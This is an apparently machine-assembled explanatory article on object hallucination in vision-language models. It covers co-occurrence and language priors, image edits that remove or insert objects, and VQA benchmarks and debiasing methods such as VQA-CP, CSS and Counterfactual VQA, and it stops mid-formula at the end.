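# Testing Object Hallucination by Removing and Inserting Objects in Images

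## Object hallucination and co-occurrence

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text, such as a question, and responds in text. Suppose someone takes a photograph of a kitchen, erases the sink, fills the gap with more countertop, and asks the model whether there is a sink in the image. If the model answers yes, it has reported an object that is not in the image, an error researchers call object hallucination. It probably made this error because kitchens usually have sinks. Comparing a model's answers before and after an object is erased or added can show how much the model relies on what scenes usually contain.

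Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, list kitchen sinks, stop signs at crossroads and trains on railways among the objects that models often mention because the scene makes them likely. When they covered up objects in photographs, models of several sizes and designs still reported them. *AutoHallusion* (2024) records that after the bar stools were removed from an image of a modern kitchen, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, said there were bar stools in the image. In another exchange, it placed them at the kitchen island. That second exchange is weaker evidence, because the question began with a list of the objects in the scene and the list included white stools.

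### How a vision-language model is built

Most of these models consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers, its features. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, an image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The connector, which some papers call a projector or an alignment module, converts the features into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model takes in the converted patches along with the question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each step. The answer to a yes-or-no question depends almost entirely on whether "yes" or "no" gets the higher probability at the first step.

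*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps in training these models. Engineers first train a vision encoder on images and, separately, a language model on text. They then align the two on captioned images until the language model can produce a sensible caption for an image. Last, they fine-tune all or part of the combined model on instructions and questions about particular images. At any of these steps, the model can learn that sinks go with kitchens.

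Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) compared eleven models in *Believing Is Seeing*, and some do not fit the three-part design. Fuyu-8B has no vision encoder and passes raw image patches through a single linear layer. Emu3 converts the image into discrete tokens that share a vocabulary with its text tokens. Llama-3.2 keeps the image out of the text sequence and accesses it through cross-attention.

Li and colleagues use "object hallucination" only for errors about whether an object is present. Getting the colour of a real sink wrong, or counting two sinks where there is one, is a different mistake. Not every false report of an object comes from co-occurrence. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) list co-occurrence with two other factors: how uncertain the model was when it produced the object's name, and how late in the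 text the name appeared, since later passages contain more errors.

### The co-occurrence prior

A co-occurrence prior is a model's learned expectation that an object is present, given the scene or the other objects in it. It is a conditional probability, P(sink | kitchen), and one can estimate the corresponding frequency in a collection of labelled images by counting. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, write it as

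P(B | A) = C(A ∩ B) / C(A),

where C(A) is the number of images that contain A and C(A ∩ B) the number that contain both. If 500 photographs show a kitchen and 400 of those show a sink, P(sink | kitchen) is 0.8. The reverse probability is a different number, and a smaller one if many of the sinks are in bathrooms.

The direction of the conditional probability matters when choosing which object to erase. For ReactBench, Zhou and colleagues kept a pair of objects if it occurred together at least 50 times and the larger of its two conditional probabilities was at least 0.2. A pair easily passes this filter when a rare object nearly always appears beside a common one. But erasing the rare object leaves a common one that seldom appears with it, so the remaining object may do little to mislead the model into reporting the erased one.

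Another weakness of raw conditional probability is that it favours common objects. Chairs appear so often that P(chair | A) is fairly high for almost any indoor object A. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) instead uses pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)), which is positive only when two objects appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. For each absent object, it sums this score over the objects in the picture, then selects the absent object with the highest total as the one a model is most likely to hallucinate.

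All of these counts describe a dataset and don't measure what a model has learned. Li and colleagues provided the early evidence that the two are connected. They had four models describe photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object, and looked at the objects the models made up. In photographs with a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the invented objects, depending on the model, were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables. Those ten are only an eighth of the 80 labeled kinds, so they were heavily overrepresented. But across the dataset, between 42% and 55% of the invented objects were among its ten most frequent, regardless of what else was in the picture. Much of the overrepresentation may therefore come from frequency alone, and the correlation isn't enough to determine how much.

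A co-occurrence prior can be in the language model or in the visual features. The language model was trained on a great deal of text in which "sink" follows "kitchen". Yang and colleagues attribute the error to this source: the language model dominates the vision encoder, and "keyboard" readily follows "office" whatever the picture shows. A vision encoder trained on photographs of whole scenes may also produce much the same features for a tiled wall, a tap and a draining rack whether or not there is a basin beneath them. Those features may already favour "sink" before the language model processes them. Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*, allow for both sources when they attribute some correct answers to guesses based on global visual patterns or the language model's biases.

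The two carriers are hard to tell apart from a model's answers. The question "Is there a sink in the image?" does not mention a kitchen, so the word association can start only after the visual features have indicated one, and the image is involved either way. In one ReactBench case, an editor had erased a laptop from a picture of a desk. A model that reasoned in writing before answering noted a telephone, a monitor, a desk and a printer, called the place an office, and said a laptop was on the desk. Its visual features may have suggested a laptop from the start, or the word "office" in its own reasoning may have done so.

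Some direct evidence points to the language model as the source of hallucination, and some points to the vision encoder. *NoLan* (2026) took cases in which LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, tested the model's vision encoder alone, and found that it could tell with high accuracy whether the object was present, which suggests that the language model is at fault. However, the absent objects in that test were random, and the encoder may be less accurate about objects that would fit the scene, such as a sink in a kitchen. In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) removed every person from a photograph and found that all the models they tried still mentioned people. They suspected the visual encoder that many such models share.

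### When relying on a prior is reasonable

Expecting a sink in a kitchen is not a fault. Whether it leads to a bad answer depends on how good the view is, and Bayes' rule makes the dependence exact. In its odds form the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Here the likelihood ratio is the probability of the visual evidence if there is a sink, divided by its probability if there is none. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of kitchen photographs include a sink, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. In a dim, blurred photograph, the counter looks unbroken, but the poor image could easily hide a sink, so this view is a third as likely with a sink as without one. The odds become 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, and the probability of a sink is still 4/7, about 57%. In a sharp, well-lit photograph, the same unbroken counter might be a fiftieth as likely with a sink as without one.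 The odds are then 4/50, and the probability of a sink drops to about 7%.

With the poor view, then, "yes" is the better guess, although it will be wrong 43% of the time. With the clear view it is an error, and a model that gives it has either leaned on the prior too heavily or failed to take in what the picture shows. The crossover comes at a likelihood ratio of 1/4, where the evidence exactly cancels the prior. Other priors move it, as these equally invented figures show:

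| Prior belief that the object is there | After weak evidence of absence (1/3) | After strong evidence of absence (1/50) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 57% | 7% |
| 99% | 97% | 66% |

The top row applies to some of the pairs in ReactBench, which used a threshold of 0.2. A prior that weak should not produce a "yes" even from a reasoner without access to the image.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which Yang and colleagues use to explain hallucination. The log-odds of claiming an object are a term for visual evidence plus a term for the prior, so a heavily skewed prior can outweigh clear visual evidence. Their prior depends only on the text, but in the kitchen example the image affects both terms, because the rest of the room creates the expectation of a sink and the stretch of counter where it would be provides evidence against one.

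Actual models behave somewhat like this. Vankadaru and DuTell showed models unusual images, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot, and measured whether they completed a statement about the picture with the expected word or the correct one. They blurred the images or added noise in steps, and measured the strength of each prior by the model's preference when it saw no image. Clarity and prior strength both affected the outcome on ten of the eleven models, and their effects added in log-odds, with little sign of interaction. On the seven models where they could set the blur at a fixed input size, the strongest blur lowered the rate of correct answers by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong. But the two factors together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between items, so their sum describes a tendency and is not useful for predicting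 a single answer. Even on the clean images, models chose the expected word between 18% and 36% of the time, and these are the cases that should be called errors.

Human viewers' accuracy helps show that the view was clear. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) erased one essential part from an object in each of 452 photograph pairs, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. Nine models released in 2026 correctly identified the part as not visible in 40% to 70% of the edited photographs, and answered correctly on at least 94% of the originals. Three annotators were right about the edited photographs 98% of the time. Their score is slightly inflated because their own answers determined which edits were redone, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap. The test removes parts of objects rather than objects that usually appear together, and bicycles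 without handlebars are much rarer than kitchens without sinks. The closer comparison is therefore the bottom row of the table, where even strong evidence leaves a careful reasoner leaning towards the wrong answer.

A model may give a false "yes" because it has a strong prior or because it perceives the image poorly, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. *DO-Bench* (2026) tries to separate these causes within a single scene. It strengthens the contextual prior in steps while keeping the image fixed, and it crops the image towards an object that is present to test whether a closer view helps.

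### Edited images

A counterfactual image is a copy of an image with one chosen thing altered and the rest unchanged. The usual tool is inpainting, in which a program fills a masked region of the image with generated content that fits its surroundings. A removal edit deletes an object and fills the gap with plausible background. An insertion edit adds an object, such as the black metal bench added beside a pond in ReactBench. A replacement edit swaps one object for another. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing a person on skis with a bear, where the worry is that a model will then overlook the skis.

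To remove an object, Moon and colleagues used one program to trace its outline, widened the mask a little, and used a second program, LaMa, to fill it. People then checked the results, because a leftover shadow or part, such as a cat's tail, can reveal what was removed. One of the rejected images still had a faucet in it. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) replaces objects in two stages, first clearing the object away and then painting another into the space. It also makes a version with the same kind of object painted back in, to show the effect of the repainting alone.

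Yang and colleagues covered the object with an opaque patch instead of inpainting it. A sink behind the patch might still be there, so "yes" is not as plainly wrong as it would be over bare countertop, even though they asked about a *visible* object. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) points out that inpainting has its own drawback, since the program fills the hole according to its own prior and may also change things outside the mask. A program that has learned what kitchens look like could well paint the sink back in.

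Editing the image is useful because objects in ordinary photographs tend to appear with their usual companions. Suppose one model detects the sink itself, while another answers "yes" whenever it is shown a kitchen. Both answer correctly on every photograph of a kitchen with a sink, so such photographs cannot distinguish them. Moon and colleagues make this objection to tests that vary only the question. Photographs of kitchens without sinks could help, but they tend to differ in other ways too, such as being taken from closer up or showing a half-built room. Erasing the sink leaves the rest of the kitchen in place, so the first model should switch to "no" while the second still answers "yes".

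An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Villa and colleagues erased a tennis racquet from a cluttered scene, and the model InstructBLIP listed a racquet both before and after. They call the first answer a "hidden hallucination", meaning that it was correct but not based on the racquet itself. They may be right, but the model could also have seen the racquet in the original image and relied on the rest of the scene once the racquet was gone, since either would have been enough for it to list one. The two answers do show that the racquet was not necessary for the model to list it.

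## Language priors in visual question answering and counterfactual training samples

The worry that a model may make little use of the image when answering is older than current vision-language models. It arose in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a free-form question about a picture. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the task with a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Most of the systems that followed were classifiers, which picked an answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more common ones. Later tests of object hallucination borrowed several precautions from studies of how much these systems used the image.

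### What a model answers without the image

A model's language prior is P(a | Q), the probability it gives to answer a when it has only the question Q. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) write the prior this way in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. When the model also has the image I, the probability it gives to the answer is P(a | Q, I). An experimenter measures the language prior by withholding the image and recording the model's answer.

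Researchers can estimate a model's reliance on language priors in two ways. One is to give a trained model the question with no image, or with a plain gray one. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models chose the correct option 49% to 60% of the time without the image and 57% to 94% of the time with it. The other is to train a separate "blind" model on questions and answers only. The blind model's accuracy measures how predictable a dataset's answers are from the wording of its questions, but a full model may have learned to rely on that wording more or less than the blind model did.

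A strong language prior doesn't prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. *DatBench* (2026) describes a model that, without an image, reasoned that a toilet was white because toilets usually are. The same model might well identify the color of a pink toilet correctly if it had the photograph.

The language prior is also narrower than the co-occurrence prior. Without the image, a model asked about a sink can rely only on how common sinks are and how often the answer to such questions is "yes".

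Many questions in the first VQA dataset could be answered correctly without looking at the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a..." was 87% accurate, even when the rest of the question and the image were ignored. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, had already reported that "yes" was the right answer to 68% of yes-or-no questions and that a network with no access to the images could answer more than 78% of them correctly.

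The surplus of "yes" came from the way people wrote the questions. They could see the picture, and hardly anyone asks whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one. When a question began "Is there a clock", the answer was "yes" 98% of the time. In data like this, a question about an object is strong evidence that the object is there. A model that learns this will tend to answer "yes" wrongly about any absent object, even one that would be out of place in the scene. This differs from wrongly reporting a sink in a kitchen because kitchens usually have one.

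Language priors also made high scores hard to interpret. In the tests by Goyal and colleagues, a blind model, which received no image, scored 48% on the original dataset. That was four-fifths of the 60% scored by MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA challenge. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined behaviour instead of scores and called the models of the time "stubborn" because they tended to keep the same answer when the image changed.

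### Two images for each question

Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not have fixed this. The answer to "Is there a clock" questions is more often "yes", while the answer to 69% of questions beginning "Is the man standing" is "no". These biases can cancel out across the dataset while the answers to both kinds of question remain easy to guess. Goyal and colleagues therefore wanted the answers to each question to vary more, which means raising the entropy (the spread) of P(A | Q) and not just that of P(A).

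Zhang and colleagues had done this for yes-or-no questions about clipart scenes. They showed workers a scene and a question and asked them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers could not do this for about 6% of the test scenes, for instance because the clipart library had no rain. On the balanced scenes, a model given only the question did no better than chance. These pairs closely resemble today's counterfactual images, but the researchers thought making them from real photographs was nearly impossible.

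For photographs, Goyal and colleagues searched for a partner image instead of making one. They used features from an image-recognition network to find each photograph's 24 nearest neighbours. A worker saw these 24 images with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For example, the question "What is the woman doing?" needed an image with a woman in it. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

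The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable image among the 24, often because the object was too small or the needed answer was too rare, as with bananas that are not yellow. For another 9% or so, the new majority answer was the same as the old one. These gaps help explain why a blind model still scored 67% on the yes-or-no questions of VQA v2. If every such question had come with one "yes" image and one "no" image, the model could have answered only about half of them correctly.

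Models trained on the original data did worse on the balanced data. MCB's accuracy dropped from 60.4% to 54.2% overall, and from 81.2% to 70.4% on yes-or-no questions. Comparison with a blind model, which sees no images, suggests that the models lost accuracy mostly because the language prior helped them less. The blind model lost 6.8 points, and the three models that used images lost between 6.1 and 6.8. The partner images are also harder, since they closely resemble the originals, but this can't explain the blind model's loss.

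On these pairs, an attention-based model called HieCoAtt, trained on the original data, gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of cases and got both right in only 13.5%. Training on the balanced data changed these figures to 49.4% and 17.7%. These paired results are better evidence that the model neglected the images than a drop in average accuracy would be. However, they don't show which visual detail the model missed, because two similar photographs differ in many ways besides the one that changes the answer.

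### Different answers in training and test

VQA v2 still had similar answer distributions in training and test, so any remaining priors a model learned in training also helped it on the test set. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage by rearranging the existing questions into a benchmark called VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

They pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by their first few words and their correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into one group if both answers were "white". They then assigned whole groups to training or test so that nearly all the words in the test questions also occurred in training. In VQA-CP v2, the version made from VQA v2, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in test, although the kind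 of photograph is the same in both.

Accuracy fell by 23 to 32 points for all the models they tried:

| Model | Uses the image | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | No | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Blind recurrent network | No | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| The same kind of network with image features | Yes | 51.6 | 19.7 |
| Neural Module Networks | Yes | 51.6 | 27.5 |
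| Stacked Attention Networks | Yes | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| MCB | Yes | 59.7 | 36.3 |

Adding the image to the recurrent network raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by less than four points. An example closer to object hallucination comes from VQA-CP v1, the older version of the benchmark, where accuracy on questions beginning "Is there a" dropped by about 70% for every model. The usual answer to those questions was "no" in training and the correct answer was "yes" in the test, so the models answered "no" about objects that were in the picture. These false "no" answers came from the same reliance on the prior that produces false "yes" answers.

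These drops in accuracy exaggerate how little the models used the images. Because each group was placed entirely in the training set or the test set, a model may have had no training examples in which "yes" was the correct answer to a question with a certain opening. Its prior for "yes" on such questions would then be close to zero, and even a perfect Bayesian reasoner would lose accuracy.

Agrawal and colleagues also built a model, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the image from working out what kind of answer the question needs. It scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, against 25.0% for Stacked Attention Networks, the model they based it on. On VQA v2, where the language prior still helps, GVQA scored almost four points lower than Stacked Attention Networks, as one would expect of a model that relies less on that prior.

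VQA-CP had a more serious weakness as a target for new methods. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, pointed out that an answer that is common for a type of question in its training set tends to be rare in its test set, and vice versa. They wrote a program that read only the first words of a question and drew an answer at random, favouring those that had been rare in training. It got 83% of the yes-or-no questions and 49% of the number questions right, better than any of the published methods they compared. When they discarded the top answer of an ordinary trained model each time, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 43% to 82%, because reversing the answers of a model that is usually wrong on such questions makes it usually right.

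Nobody would seriously use these tricks, but a method can benefit from the same inversion without its designers intending it. Most groups had tuned their methods on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. They had then checked ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly balanced and an inverted prior does little damage. Teney and colleagues recommended testing the same trained model on held-out questions from its own training distribution. They also recommended judging methods on the questions the benchmark labels "other", whose answers are not yes, no or a number. Random guessing gets almost none of these right.

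### Counterfactual sample synthesis

In *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) made altered copies of the training examples instead of collecting new images. Their method, CSS, hides the evidence for an answer in each copy and trains the model not to give that answer.

The models they used do not work on pixels. An object detector first finds regions in the photograph, such as a man, a shirt and a tie, and turns each region into a feature vector v. The VQA model then receives the list of vectors and the question. For the question "What color is the man's tie?", with the answer "green", the visual half of CSS works as follows:

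1. Train the model on the original image, question and answer.
2. Shortlist the objects that may matter, by comparing the names of the detected objects with the nouns in the question and answer.
3. Score each shortlisted object's contribution to the correct answer a. The score is s(a, v) = (∇ᵥP(a))ᵀ1, the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the object's features, summed over the features. A high score means that a small increase in those features would make the answer more probable.
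4. Take objects from the top of the ranking until their share of the total, after exponentiating the scores, exceeds 0.65. These are the critical objects. Remove their vectors from the list.
5. Assign new answers. Run the model on the critical objects alone and note its top few answers. Delete those from the correct answers of the original example, and use whatever is left as the target for the altered one.
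6. Train the model on the altered example too.

With invented scores of 2 for the tie, 1 for the shirt and 0 for the man, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The tie's share of the total is 7.39/11.11, or 67%, so only the tie is critical. If the model can answer "green" from the tie's vector, CSS deletes "green" from the target. This usually leaves the target empty, so the model learns to give every answer a low score. Chen and colleagues describe the new label as "not green".

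The other half of CSS alters the question. It scores the words in the same way, keeps the opening ("what color"), and replaces the most important remaining word, here "tie", with a mask token. Each training example gets one of the two alterations, with equal probability in the best-performing setting. An extended version, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), assigns soft answers in step 5.

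CSS deletes entries from a list of region features instead of editing the photograph. This takes little compute and avoids the visible traces of inpainting, but it leaves no altered picture for a person to check. The deletion may also be incomplete. The region around the man can include his tie, and that region's vector stays in the list if only the tie's own vector is critical. The new labels are also weaker than those of a real removal edit. If someone erased the tie from the photograph, the correct answer to "Is there a tie?" would become "no". CSS only removes "yes" as a correct answer, so it doesn't teach the model how to answer when an object is absent. Other researchers were by then generating altered images for VQA, and later work removed objects at the pixel level.

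Chen and colleagues added CSS to LMH, an earlier method that trains a question-only model beside the main one so that the main model concentrates on examples the question alone doesn't settle. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 52.45% to 58.95%, a record at the time, but accuracy on VQA v2 fell by 1.7 points. Masking only objects, not words, achieved most of the gain, reaching 58.23% on VQA-CP v2. Without LMH, CSS raised an ordinary model called UpDn only from 39.68% to 41.16%, so most of the gain depended on combining CSS with LMH.

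Chen and colleagues argued that CSS makes a model rely on the right objects. As evidence, they showed that the objects that most influenced its answers were more closely related to the question after CSS was added. But they measured this relation with the same word-similarity score that selects objects for masking during training, so some improvement was to be expected.

There was already reason to be careful about such claims. Shrestha and colleagues examined two related methods, HINT and SCR, which train a model to be sensitive to the regions that people consider important for an answer. Both improved UpDn considerably on VQA-CP v2. Shrestha and colleagues then reversed the importance scores, so that the methods directed the model to irrelevant regions. They also tried random scores:

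| Regions favoured in training | HINT (%) | SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |

The versions also tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. When Shrestha and colleagues compared the relevant-region version with each of the others, between 89% and 92% of the results agreed. They argue that the extra training objective weakens the prior by interfering with learning in general. As evidence, they trained UpDn to push the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the examples, with no information about regions, and reached 48.9%. Nearly all the improvement was on yes-or-no questions, where "no" is more common in training and "yes" in test.

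Shrestha and colleagues did not test CSS, but Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) did in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They gave its visual half human importance scores, then reversed the scores and got almost the same accuracy. They also tried keeping CSS's two rounds of training but replacing the masks with a penalty on the answers in which the model had been most confident. Combined with LMH, this version did about as well as CSS on VQA-CP but very badly on VQA v2. Masking critical objects, which makes the method counterfactual, may therefore have contributed little to CSS's record result.

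Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, partly defend methods like HINT and SCR. The region features often lack the information needed to answer a question, and then directing a model to the right region can't help. When they corrected the evaluation so that the relevant information was present, the methods worked much better. So the negative results may be due more to poor image features than to a flaw in the idea of training a model to use the right evidence. Those results still show that a higher VQA-CP score doesn't prove a model has begun to use that evidence.

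### Subtracting the effect of the question

In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) leave the training examples unchanged and correct the answer at test time. They object that methods such as CSS change the training prior by adding examples, when VQA-CP was meant to test whether a model can overcome a skewed prior.

Their model scores each answer in three branches: from the question q, from the image v, and from the two together, which they call the knowledge k. It then fuses the three into a single score Z. With an asterisk marking an input that the model does not get, the total effect of question and image on an answer's score is

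TE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*),

and the direct effect of the question is

NDE = Z(q, v\*, k\*) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves what they call the total indirect effect:

TIE = TE − NDE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*).

The model chooses the answer with the highest TIE, which is how much an answer's score rises once the image is available. A branch can't run without its input, so Niu and colleagues replace the missing output with a learned constant c that is the same for every answer.

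In one version, the fused score is log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the photograph shows green bananas and the question is "What color are the bananas?" To keep the arithmetic short, let c be 0 and let the image-only branch give 0 to both answers. The other branch scores are invented:

| Answer | Question branch | Joint branch | Full score | Score without the image | TIE |
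|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 0 | −0.049 | −0.049 | 0 |
| Green | 1 | 1.5 | −0.079 | −0.313 | 0.234 |

The model would answer "yellow" based on the full score. But the score for "yellow" comes entirely from the question, while the image raises the score for "green", so subtracting the question's contribution changes the answer to "green".

The correction can also go too far. Suppose the bananas are yellow, and the joint branch gives 1.5 to "yellow" and 0.2 to "green". The full score is now correctly higher for "yellow", but the TIE is higher for "green", at 0.050 against 0.038. The logarithm flattens out at high scores, so an answer that the question already favours can gain little. Training adjusts the branches and the constant together, which may prevent much of this. On VQA v2, the correction left UpDn's accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.5%, but lowered that of another base model,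 S-MRL, by about two points.

On VQA-CP v2, the correction took UpDn from 39.74% to 53.55%, and S-MRL from 38.46% to 55.05%. The breakdown by type of answer puts these figures, and those of CSS, in a different light:

| Method on VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.3 | 11.9 | 46.1 | 39.7 |
| UpDn with Counterfactual VQA | 91.2 | 13.0 | 45.0 | 53.6 |
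| LMH | 69.8 | 44.5 | 45.5 | 52.5 |
| LMH with CSS | 84.4 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Random guessing with the prior inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 |

Nearly all of Counterfactual VQA's gain is on yes-or-no questions, where inverted guessing does almost as well, and its accuracy on "other" questions fell by a point. The evidence for CSS is stronger because it gained 2.7 points on "other" questions, which inverted guessing can't explain, though its gains on the remaining two question types only bring it level with inverted guessing.

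For object hallucination, the subtraction is also limited because it removes only the direct effect of the question. The rest of a kitchen can raise the score of "yes" for a question about a sink, and the formula keeps that increase because it comes from the image.

### What polling tests inherited

A polling question such as "Is there a chair in the image?" has the same form as the questions in the first VQA dataset that a model could often answer correctly by saying "yes" without looking at the image. If a test asked only about objects in the picture, a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. Polling tests therefore also need questions about absent objects, and the strictest tests also score answers in matched pairs, as the design of VQA v2 made possible.

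*NaturalBench* (2024) applied the idea to newer models, using pairs of photographs and questions whose answers differ between the two photographs. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) describes three ways to score NaturalBench's sets of two images and two questions: a model can get credit for answering one question correctly on both images, both questions correctly on one image, or all four combinations correctly. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the individual combinations right but never answers a question correctly on both images. Random guessing does so 25% of the time and gets all four combinations right about 6% of the time.

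Tests of object hallucination also inherit the concern that a model can answer correctly without using the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces today's tests without images back to Goyal and colleagues. Such tests are still needed. When *DatBench* gave 27 models its questions without the images, more than 70% of the questions in its general category were answerable. Discarding these questions addresses the language prior but not the co-occurrence prior. A model may infer a sink from seeing a kitchen, and a test that withholds the whole image can't detect this because it hides the kitchen too.

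## Edits that should change an answer and edits that should not

A model can still use the rest of the scene when an image is edited, but not when the image is missing. However, scoring the model's new answer requires knowing whether the edit changed the correct answer.

An edit to an image is invariant for a question if the correct answer stays the same, and covariant if the correct answer changes in a way known beforehand. Erasing one of three dogs is covariant for "How many dogs are there?", because the answer should drop from 3 to 2. The same edit is invariant for "What color is the sofa?" *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses this distinction to check its edited images. For each edit, a language model writes about five short questions, some about facts that should have stayed the same and some about facts that should have changed. A second model answers them from the edited image, and *SafetyPairs*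 rejects the edit if any answer is wrong.

Researchers who test language software make the same distinction. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes CheckList, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues. It includes invariance tests, in which a change to the text should not change the answer, and directional expectation tests, in which it should change the answer in a certain way.

A model fails if it changes its answer after an invariant edit, which should leave the answer the same, or keeps its answer after a covariant edit, which should change it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that image classifiers did both, reacting to changes irrelevant to the task and overlooking relevant ones. A tester needs both kinds of edit because a model that ignores the image and answers from the question alone never changes its answer,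 so it passes every invariant test despite failing every covariant one.

### Hard cases

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, tested VQA systems with both kinds of edit. In one example, the question is what color a surfboard is, and the edit removes the person. Removing the person doesn't change the board's color, and the person was no evidence about it, so a changed answer is a clear fault. It would be less clear if the person had covered most of the board, because the inpainting program would then have painted most of the board itself.

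Another question was which room a photograph showed. The models correctly answered "kitchen" only after the edit removed a bowl. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the models had given too much weight to the bowl, which they associated with bathrooms. The room is a kitchen with or without the bowl, so the edit is invariant. But a bowl is evidence about a room, and a sensible viewer might also change their mind when it disappears. Suppose the rest of the scene favors a kitchen over a bathroom by 3 to 2, and such a bowl is twice as likely in a bathroom as in a kitchen. The odds are then 3 to 4 with the bowl in view, so "bathroom" is the better guess, but removing the bowl returns them to about 3 to 2 and makes "kitchen" the better guess.

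The flip is therefore a fault only if the rest of the picture was enough to settle the question. Here it probably was, because a microwave was visible in the background. If the microwave puts the odds at 50 to 1, the bowl only lowers them to 25 to 1. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into its scoring. If a model recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield, and an edit removes the headlights, "car" is still a valid answer because the other two cues are enough. The model fails only if its explanation still cites the headlights.

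Shadows cause a different problem. Segmentation masks normally outline an object without its shadow, so erasing a person from a beach can leave the person's shadow on the sand. The leftover shadow doesn't matter for a question about the color of the surfboard, but it does for "Is there a person?" because it suggests that someone is there. Erasing the shadow too solves this, but it may remove the best evidence for another question, such as whether the sun is shining.

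When the erased object stands in front of another, the inpainting program has to invent what was behind it. After an edit removed the giraffes from one photograph, the models no longer reported the partly hidden zebras. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models had confused zebras with giraffes, but the edit may also have left too little of the zebras to recognize. *VICO* (2026), a method that edits photographs to make training data, is stricter about such cases. It protects the objects the answer depends on and rejects edits that change a spatial relation the question asks about.

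### Removal tests on classifiers

Two earlier studies developed the removal technique on systems that take no question as input. In *Adversarial Scene Editing*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2018) built a program that finds and erases objects of a chosen kind. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which networks learn by competing. One network selects the pixels to delete and is trained to lower an object classifier's score, while another fills the hole and is trained to make it look real. Shetty and colleagues did not let the classifier adapt to the erasures, because when it did, it learned to predict the erased object from its surroundings. They also found that masks drawn tightly around an object leave a silhouette that reveals what was erased. When the program erased a person, three human judges all agreed that the person was gone in 30% of the images made with tight masks and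 in 73% of those made with slightly wider masks.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, then used removal to measure how much classifiers rely on context. Take a photograph with a keyboard and a monitor, and make two copies, one without the keyboard and one without the monitor. If S is the classifier's score for "keyboard", it should satisfy

S(image without monitor) ≥ S(image without keyboard),

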